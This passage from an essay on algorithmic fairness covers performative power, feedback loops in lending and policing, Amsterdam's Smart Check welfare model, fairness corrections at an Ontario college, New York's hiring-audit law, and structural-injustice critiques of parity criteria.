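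P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over everyone in U. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the different models it could use. z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" measures how far apart they are. E averages over chance, and "sup" takes the largest effect among the possible actions. Performative power is therefore the greatest average change the firm could cause in people's data.

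Suppose the bank now offers ordinary terms and could switch to treating its borrowers as 0.8 risks. The switch would raise each borrower's probability of default by 0.3, so the bank's performative power over them is at least 0.3. If they are a quarter of the borrowers in town, its power over the town's borrowers is at least 0.075.

An investigator can estimate a lower limit on a platform's power from any single action, without understanding the whole market. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first produced an extra 0.0048 clicks per appearance, an increase of 21% over the second position's average. Treating this as power over all users requires assuming that one person's clicks do not affect another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar calculation for Google and shopping comparison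 sites, based on online field experiments in which consistently moving the top result down could reduce its clicks by up to 66%. In a thought experiment, they combine this finding with assumptions about how much of a site's traffic comes from Google and how often the site ranks near the top, and calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's visitors.

Competition reduces performative power because people can leave. Hardt and colleagues model applicants who put effort into meeting a firm's criteria, for example by changing the videos they post so that a platform will promote them. If acceptance is worth £500 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth £400, the applicant will put in at most £100 worth of effort. The firm's power is at most proportional to the difference between the two values. It is greatest when the firm is a monopolist that can tailor its decisions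 to each individual.

With two competing firms, performative power can fall to zero. The proof assumes that the firms offer equivalent services and judge people by a threshold on a single feature, that everyone chooses the better offer, and that neither firm will adopt a rule that loses money. Competition then drives both thresholds down to the lowest level at which the firms don't lose money. In a similar result from economics, price competition between two sellers of identical goods is enough to eliminate profit.

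If a rival bank offered the 1,000 borrowers ordinary terms, they could switch to it, and a default rate of 50% there would show that the score of 0.8 was wrong. But if both banks bought their scores from the same company, switching would not help. Hardt and colleagues make the related point that colluding firms regain the power of a monopolist. Defendants cannot switch to another court, and hospital patients may have little more choice.

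Performative power can change outcomes without making a forecast come true. A traffic service with millions of users can greatly change how busy a road is, but mostly in the opposite direction from its forecast. For performative power to make a forecast come true, people's outcomes must move towards the prediction, as they do when an institution responds to an unfavourable forecast by making someone's situation worse. Performative power measures only the size of the change. Hardt and colleagues stress that it is distinct from harm, and a hospital whose nurses keep patients well has a lot of it.

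### Equal base rates through unequal stakes

The impossibility result takes each group's base rate as given. If people respond to how an institution classifies them, the institution can influence base rates and could try to equalise them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) examines what equalising them would require.

In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as declaring all their income. Compliance has a cost c, which differs from person to person and is negative for those who would comply anyway. An algorithm then receives imperfect evidence of what the person did and decides whether to clear them. Here the target outcome is compliance and a flag means being cleared, so both are desirable. Penn and Patty call the benefit of being cleared, r, the stakes. The algorithm clears a share (1 − FNR) of those who comply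 and a share FPR of those who do not, so a person complies if

r × (1 − FNR − FPR) ≥ c

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are low enough to satisfy this.

Suppose both groups have a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 30%, so a person complies if the cost is at most half of r. Costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1,000 in each group, but the average cost is zero in group A and £1,000 in group B.

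| | Group A | Group B, same stakes | Group B, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being cleared | £2,000 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Highest cost at which people comply | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Base rate of compliance | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 73% | 93% |

Equalised odds holds throughout. Predictive parity fails when the stakes are the same for both groups, but doubling them for group B restores it. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can satisfy both criteria for any two groups. It can equalise the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, then adjust the stakes until the base rates match, without discouraging compliance in either group. The original theorem already made an exception for equal base rates, so this result does not contradict it. Penn and Patty acknowledge that earlier researchers had noticed this solution, and their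 own contribution is to identify the unequal treatment it may require.

Equalising the base rates requires different stakes for the two groups if, at every level of cost, a smaller share of one group than of the other has costs below that level. The stakes can be the same if the groups' cost distributions cross. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, but they are twice as spread out in the first. In both groups, 84% of people have costs below 2, so the base rates are equal if the common stakes are just high enough to make those people comply. If the second group's average cost is −1 instead, the distributions cross at −2. Equal stakes can then equalise the base rates only by rewarding people for breaking the rule, which reduces compliance to 16% in both groups.

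The stakes are the difference in payoff between being cleared and not being cleared, so a reward and a punishment of the same size are mathematically equivalent. The institution in the table could give people in group B an extra £2,000 if they are cleared, or fine them an extra £2,000 if they are not. Either would satisfy both criteria, but the fine would impose heavier punishments on the group that already finds it harder to comply. Penn and Patty do not recommend a particular scheme, but they point out that fines that rise with income and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision.

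Penn and Patty prove that a solution exists, but not that it is a good one. Their algorithm clears half of the people who break the rule, and in the simplest version one group gains nothing from being cleared. An institution would also need to know how costs are distributed in each group. The model suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the decision and change what they do. It does not apply to past convictions or medical diagnoses. A company that only sells scores could not use the method, because a legislature or an agency usually sets the fines and benefits.

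### Loans and patrols over time

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Lydia Liu and colleagues introduced "delayed impact" in 2018, before the general theory appeared, to describe how decisions affect a population in the long run. For example, a loan default costs the lender money, but it also leaves the borrower worse off. Liu and colleagues found that requiring a lender to meet a standard fairness criterion may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than letting the lender pursue its own objective.

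Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Lending then raises a group's average score only if more than two-thirds of the borrowers repay. A bank required to approve equal shares of two groups, a rule called statistical parity, might lower its threshold for the poorer group and lend to 100 more people, of whom 60 repay. The scores of these 100 borrowers would fall by an average of 10 points, making it harder for them to borrow again. If the bank's original threshold had been higher, the same rule might bring in people who repay 75% of the time, and their scores would rise by an average of 12.5 points. The effect of statistical parity depends on the bank's original threshold and on how much a default lowers a credit score.

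Also in 2018, Ensign and colleagues published work on feedback loops in predictive policing. In such a loop, the prediction can change the records without changing anyone's conduct. For example, two districts might have equal amounts of crime, but the police happen to record 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If they divide next year's patrols in the same proportion and record only what the patrols see, the first district should again account for 60% of recorded offences. If they send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, they will never record another offence in the other one, and the gap will keep growing.

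This loop is easier to break than the bank's, because dividing recorded offences by patrol hours would correct for the unequal policing. How strongly such a loop affects a real police force depends on how much of the force's data comes from its own patrols, which cannot be determined from the model.

In later studies, feedback can widen or close a gap between groups, depending on what the institution does with its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2022 work on how introducing machine learning in lending can affect racial groups differently, and 2023 work on how feedback can amplify biases in a dataset. Penn and Patty describe a 2024 model by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun in which a well-chosen policy gradually makes two groups alike, so that the conflict between fairness criteria disappears.

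### Prison and reoffending

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) apply the idea of self-fulfilling prediction to criminal sentencing. In their fictional example, the police arrest Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing drugs he meant to sell. A risk assessment tool rates him as high risk, and the judge sends him to prison for five years instead of putting him on probation. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man in a robbery. The tool's prediction was correct, but he would not have met the gang on probation.

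A real case would need evidence for two causal links. The first is that scores influence sentences. Judges in some places say they use them, though many depart from the tools' recommendations. In Wisconsin, a court cited Eric Loomis's COMPAS assessment among its reasons for refusing him probation. It later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should also have asked whether it would have imposed the same sentence if the scores had been different.

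The second link is that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite several studies that found more reoffending among people sent to prison than among similar people given suspended or community sentences, and others that found such effects even for short pretrial detention. This is field evidence, but judges may imprison people because of real signs of danger that the researchers' data do not include. Prison can also make a prediction of reoffending fail, because people cannot commit offences in the community while they are locked up. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen present their argument as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found an actual case like Tyler's.

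They want developers to separate the risk a person would pose anyway from the risk the court's response would add. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly recommend models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. The bank's model would then report a 50% risk of default on ordinary terms and an 80% risk at the higher rate. A court's tool might give one figure for probation and another for five years in prison. A judge who saw both could not cite the higher figure as a reason for choosing prison, because it describes the risk Tyler would pose after serving the sentence.

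## What happened when institutions tried to meet a fairness criterion

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to meet a fairness criterion in a real case, unlike the invented ones of Tyler, the bank and the cancer centre. Starting in 2019, it designed a risk model called Smart Check, chose a criterion, corrected the model to satisfy it and tested the corrected model on residents applying for benefits. The city also gave reporters the model and helped them analyse its results, so outsiders can follow the attempt almost from start to finish.

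### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Dutch officials had good reason to worry about such mistakes, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

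The city meant Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The system flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

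The target outcome was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff applied this label subjectively, so the records could contain their biases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by investigative journalists, adds that more than half of the training cases carried the label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

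### The share of a group wrongly flagged

The city decided to equalise the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by the group's negatives only. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They also considered predictive parity, which equalises the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but thought this share measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

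The table shows how the first model treated applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of negatives (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
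| Implied base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| Implied false negative rate | about 41% | about 56% |

In the city's test cases, the base rate was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of the non-Dutch group and 43.88% of its negatives, the people without the label, so negatives were 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, of the group. The same calculation for Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86, gives about 53%. These base rates measure how often the label appeared, not how often applicants committed fraud, which an advisory council put at around 3% of applications.

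The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth suggests the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed about the COMPAS figures in the same way. If Amsterdam had preferred predictive parity, it would have tried to protect Dutch applicants.

The city's criterion also permits a gap in false positive rates that its officials may not have intended. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of negatives, FPR × (1 − p). If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70% without changing the base rates, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 13.70/40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, those who were not Dutch would have remained about a third more likely to face one. The criterion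 is suited to assessing how much needless investigation a community bears, which Long also thought could matter in the case of detention, but it is less suited to assessing an individual applicant's complaint.

### Reweighting the past

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers and found that they were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

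To correct the model, the data team reweighted its training data. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. A case's weight is how common such cases would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common they really are:

w = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

Suppose a city has 500 past cases from each of two groups, with errors in 300 of the first group's applications and 200 of the second's. Each error in the first group gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3, or 0.83, and each error in the second gets (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2, or 1.25, so errors count as 250 cases in each group. The model then learns from data with equal base rates and unchanged labels. Amsterdam likewise gave less weight to errors by people with non-Western nationalities and more to errors by people with Western ones.

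Reweighting corrects the data if caseworkers invented the difference between the groups, but distorts it if the difference was real. Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second possibility with 3,000 artificial datasets that had accurate labels. When a minority had the higher base rate, reweighting raised its false negative rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases for every 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this increase, not from better predictions for the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

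In the medical examples, a patient the model misses goes without care, but a welfare applicant it misses avoids an investigation. The minority in Amsterdam might therefore have welcomed the same shift. The burden would have fallen on taxpayers and on the majority, more of whom would have been investigated.

The correction worked by the city's criterion, since the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city later said that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

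The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it describes trade-offs like Amsterdam's as mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ. With the base rates above, a perfect model would have closed the gaps in false positive rates and in mistaken flags, and cut the gap in flagging from 18 percentage points to 13. Amsterdam faced a trade-off because it was redistributing the errors of a fairly inaccurate model.

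### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the pilot conflict on its results and even its dates. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

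A model will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants if more than half of its training cases warranted investigation, so an excess of investigations would not be surprising. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain, but weights chosen to offset a pattern in old cases may overcorrect if that pattern is weaker among new applicants.

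The gap may also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a 22% difference. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to err about either sex. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the difference would also be 22%, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The published accounts do not give the numbers needed to tell whether "inconclusive" is a fair description or an evasive one.

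Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

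Caseworkers went back to screening applications by hand without passing a fairness test, though the city had required the algorithm to pass one to continue. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025, a promised report on human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times.

### The Participation Council

Some of the people Smart Check would affect had asked the city to abandon it much earlier. City staff first presented the project in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, two months before a run of the first model showed heavy bias, the council advised the city to stop.

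openresearch.amsterdam records three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat features such as age as risk factors. It thought that processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables, then carried on. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

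Equalising the false positive share could at most have answered the first objection. Even if needless investigations had been spread evenly, the city would still have had to run every applicant's data through the model, and applicants would have had no more say in that decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned the objective, asking why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city was not entirely free to choose its aims. A spokesperson said that national law obliges municipalities to punish people who make mistakes.

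The Participation Council had power over the list of features, because the team changed the list after hearing its advice. The council also got what it wanted when the project ended, but Barry's distinction between power and luck suggests that this was luck. The city had rejected the council's request to stop, and ended the project 20 months later because of the pilot's results. De Koning said of the earlier, successful bias test, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the pilot had gone equally well, the city would probably have continued against the council's advice. Citizen participation therefore seems to have had a smaller part in development than the "crucial role" openresearch.amsterdam credits it with.

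The elected council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It promised to replace the system and to consult representative organisations in the meantime. The official decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the abolition was connected to it.

European privacy law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. It could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time. De Zwart had warned that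 a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and the published data cannot show whether this one did.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Amsterdam owned its model and could retrain it, but many public bodies buy predictions from a company and can adjust only the outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a public college in Ontario, Canada, could achieve in that position. The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students will not complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students it flags. The college bought an automated platform that selects the algorithm, and its data staff can see little of how the platform does so.

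The researchers could not experiment on the working system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records. They treated the replica as locked and applied six corrections from the research literature. Five used only the model's scores, students' groups and past outcomes. The sixth also used the college's data on students to train a stand-in for the locked model. The researchers measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

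In this study "positive" means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who is left off an adviser's list. A false negative is a student who would have completed the programme but is on the list. The table shows the results for domestic and international students without using either term. "Struggling" covers everyone who withdrew, failed or transferred to another institution, because the college counts all of them as unsuccessful.

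| Correction | Domestic students on the list | International students on the list | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Tune one threshold for everyone | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Fit a separate model to each group's scores | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Relabel borderline students by group | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
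| Flip predictions with a high "bias score" | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Change predictions that seem to depend on group | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| Set thresholds to list half of each group | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Most of the corrections did little to reduce the disparity between domestic and international students. The last one came close to statistical parity, but only by putting more than half of all students on the list. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues conclude that the method equalises harm, and it would list half of the international students who were going to complete anyway. But it would also find 84% of struggling domestic students and 91% of struggling international ones, so it might be the best of the methods compared for a college with enough advisers.

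McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that bring the figures on an institution's dashboard closer together while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is the "bias score" method applied to gender. Before the correction, the system wrongly listed 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men as struggling. Afterwards, both figures were below 1%. But the system now missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. The gaps between women and men shrank for both kinds of error, so the system moved closer to equalised odds, but far fewer struggling students of either sex would have heard from an adviser.

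The college had recorded the gender of 154 students as unknown, a category that combines non-binary students with people who did not answer. Only 42 of them were in the test data, and the published rates imply that 18 of these completed their programmes. The uncorrected system wrongly listed 6 of the 18, a much higher rate than for women or men, but one student more or less would change that rate by nearly 6 percentage points. The group was too small for any of the six methods to learn much from it.

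### Group size as a sign of disadvantage

Two corrections widened the gap between international and domestic students. Both methods are supposed to favour a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' code took the smallest group to be the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Relabelling borderline students widened this gap from 16 percentage points to 21. The other method, which targets predictions that seem to depend on a student's group, changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The published rates imply that roughly 580 of these students were struggling, and the correction took them off the list.

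McConvey and colleagues describe the corrections as favouring the group that was already better placed. That is true if being on the list is mainly a stigma. If it is mainly an offer of help, the corrections harmed struggling international students, whom the system already missed most often, by leaving even more of them without support. In either case the change would have been visible, because the gap in predicted success grew, so these two failures do not quite fit the definition of fairness theatre.

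McConvey and colleagues attribute the immediate failure to the group-size rule, but argue that it persists because procurement leaves institutions unable to detect or override it. Their own follow-up test casts doubt on this. They reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Relabelling borderline students narrowed the gap from 16 points to about 9. It missed fewer struggling international students (46% instead of 56%) and more struggling domestic ones (50% instead of 44%). The other method changed nothing, because its code could correct only a minority.

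A college that had its students' scores and residency status could have applied the new rule without any help from the vendor, by comparing two percentages before choosing which group to favour. The original rule therefore looks like an avoidable design error, which the researchers themselves made when they turned published methods into code. They acknowledge that each failure has a plain technical explanation, and that the new rule is also only a proxy, since a low rate of predicted success does not prove that a group is disadvantaged.

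Power may still explain why such an error would persist. A college that bought a ready-made correction might not know the rule existed, and its advisers would see only the adjusted list. Students left off the list would have no way to find out. The study makes this plausible but does not test it, because no college staff used the corrections and no vendor refused a request.

McConvey and colleagues' study also lacks a comparison with a college that has full access to its model. They note that researchers with full access have found similar trade-offs, so the vendor's restrictions cannot be the whole explanation. The college itself, not the vendor, had decided to count a transfer to another institution as a failure. Public funding for Ontario's colleges fell from 54% to 32% over a decade, which helps explain why they have so few advisers and why they buy prediction systems.

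The figures come from a replica, which may make different errors from the college's real system. Some past students may also have completed their programmes only because an adviser contacted them, and the records do not show which.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City required employers to measure disparities but not to reduce them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer who uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

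The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The ratio measures distance from statistical parity, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers do not have to act on the result under the city's guidance.

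Whether New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a tool is covered if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the tool alone, give its output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion that people have reached. A tool is therefore covered if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. The same tool is not covered if the employer weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule anyone, and applicants cannot see the weights.

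Auditors have considerable discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether the audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. This choice can matter a great deal, since Albright found that judges in Kentucky responded differently to identical scores.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of just 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The number is hard to interpret because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool is not covered, or might be breaking the law.

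The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

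The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A change to the state's human rights law may do more to give the ratios some force, because it requires employers to justify any practice that has a disparate impact. A poor ratio on an employer's own website could then become evidence against it.

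### Separating power from other causes

Amsterdam had nearly all the power over design that the Ontario college lacked, including access to the code and training data and the freedom to retrain, and its correction also moved errors from one group to another. This counts against blaming the vendor's restrictions for every such failure. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much the restrictions matter. Amsterdam investigated people for possible wrongdoing, while the college offered them help. Amsterdam also made one correction to a model in use, whereas the researchers in Ontario tried six on historical records.

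Researchers could make a better comparison with the Ontario data. They could give one team the locked replica and another the full model, with the same time and the same criterion to meet, and count the struggling students each team's system missed. Any consistent difference would be an effect of access. The comparison would not show whether colleges with more access would use it to benefit their students.

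Amsterdam's case bears more directly on who chooses the criterion. One could show the figures for the first model to randomly formed panels of welfare applicants, caseworkers and other residents, and ask each which gap to close. A panel that chose the city's measure would shift errors away from non-Dutch applicants, while one that chose predictive parity would shift them away from Dutch applicants. If the panels consistently disagreed, the city's choice of criterion would partly depend on who made it.

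New York's published audits come only from employers who have accepted that the law applies to them. The department could inspect a random sample of employers, whether or not they had published an audit, and ask each to demonstrate its hiring process. That would show how many covered tools had not been audited, and whether their ratios were worse than the published ones.

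## Structural injustice, domination and the limits of parity

If every hiring tool in New York selected all groups at the same rate, each tool would have a perfect impact ratio. Employers could still reject applicants without giving a reason and use tools that nobody has shown to predict job performance. Critics argue that parity (any requirement that a rate be equal across groups) will always miss some problems of this kind, because it compares people only with one another, at the moment of decision. It therefore cannot measure power that somebody holds over all of them, or power that shaped their lives long before.

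### A perfect prediction in an unjust society

According to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose classic account is quoted in *Evidence Without Injustice*, structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large categories of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their capacities. Nobody has to intend the harm. Suppose a county moves its courthouse out of town, a bus company cuts an unprofitable route, and employers dismiss staff who miss shifts. Each decision may be lawful and sensible on its own, but together they make people without cars much more likely to miss a hearing and go to jail.

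Hertweck, Heitz and Loi report in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's account to algorithmic fairness in 2022. Kasirzadeh concluded that the field's current scope leaves out structural injustice, because its criteria reduce fairness to a single metric and ignore "power structures and social dynamics". In the courthouse example, an auditor could compare error rates for people with and without cars, but the formula has no term for the bus company.

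Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a similar argument by contrasting two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating people alike if they are alike at the moment of decision. Under substantive equality, it also matters whether a social hierarchy made them different and whether the decision will deepen that hierarchy. Green's main example is a pretrial tool that makes no mistakes and would therefore satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration. But a county with Broward's base rates that jailed everyone the tool flagged would detain 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants.

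Green's premises are that past and present discrimination produced the difference in risk and that jail makes the disadvantage worse. If both are true, the county would in effect punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created, while appearing fair. Kasy and Abebe use the case of perfect prediction to make a similar argument against employers. The 12-point gap violates statistical parity, but the county could close it by detaining 45% of each group. That would mean jailing some white defendants who would not be rearrested, and it would leave the practice of preventive detention in place.

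Green recommends reforming both the social conditions that precede the decision and the consequences that follow it. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime and so narrow the difference in risk. A county can also make the consequences of being high risk less harmful, for example by offering support or by no longer detaining people for minor offences. Several jurisdictions have stopped such detention without an increase in reoffending. Green would still use formal criteria where group differences do not reflect a hierarchy and the decision does not reinforce one.

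This only partly escapes the impossibility result, though Green describes it as an escape. Equal base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria, but lower stakes would leave it in place, since the caseworker programme in the earlier example had the same unequal error rates as detention. Hedden could also accept Green's whole argument, because he holds that a fair predictor can serve an unjust practice. And a county that cannot reform its schools this year still has to make decisions about defendants in the meantime.

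Hertweck and colleagues agree with Kasirzadeh but propose a narrower use for the criteria. Every real system departs from the ideal distribution of benefits and harms, and group metrics can be used to test whether some groups suffer more from the departures. This use is reasonable, but it depends on the ideal. If the ideal is to detain exactly those people who would be rearrested, Green's perfect tool never departs from it, so there are no departures to compare across groups.

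### Equal errors and unequal standing

Zhang argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that equal error rates do not treat people as equals. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which concerns how people stand towards one another and only indirectly what each of them has. On this theory, people need certain basic capabilities to relate as equals, such as food and shelter as human beings, an education as participants in the economy, and voting rights as citizens. They do not need equal amounts of everything, and a lack of skill at cards, for example, does not affect their standing.

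Zhang imagines a pretrial tool with error rates of 20% for both black and white defendants. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 adults each, including 100 defendants who would not be rearrested. The tool's errors put 20 people from each in jail. The number of adults behind bars rises from 10 to 30 in the first neighbourhood and from 100 to 120 in the second. Zhang cites research showing that when many members of a community are in prison, churches and neighbourhood associations suffer, residents have weaker networks for finding work, and even those who have never been in prison have more mental illness. If these harms grow with the number of people already behind bars, the same 20 errors do more damage in the second neighbourhood.

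Zhang calls this compounding injustice. She distinguishes it from concentrating injustice, in which one group suffers more of the harmful errors. Equalised odds can prevent concentrating injustice but does not address compounding injustice. She concludes that, if courts use such tools at all, the fairest version would lower black defendants' risk scores or apply a more lenient threshold to them. In her view, this would be so even if arrest data were unbiased, and even a court with perfect foresight should release some black defendants it knew would commit minor offences.

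Long's account of thresholds can handle much of this, because the extra harm can count towards how bad a mistake is while the scores stay the same. That seems better than changing the scores, because a county may use them for more than detention. If a score of 0.8 also qualified someone for a caseworker, lowering black defendants' scores would deprive some of them of that help.

Race is also a rough guide to the harm Zhang describes. A black defendant from the first neighbourhood would benefit from the adjustment, while a white defendant from the second would not. Zhang accepts that the communities may vary from city to city. She also considers the danger to victims, who often live in the same neighbourhoods. In Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants were rearrested for violence before trial. Relational equality itself limits how much danger is acceptable, since residents who are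 unsafe cannot live as equals either. She would leave the exact balance between fairness and safety to local democratic decisions.

The argument applies to benefits as well as punishments. Los Angeles County uses an algorithm to decide which homeless people get housing. A lottery would give everyone an equal chance, but those not selected would still have nowhere to live. Zhang argues that only ending the shortage would satisfy relational equality.

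### Equal error rates without appeal

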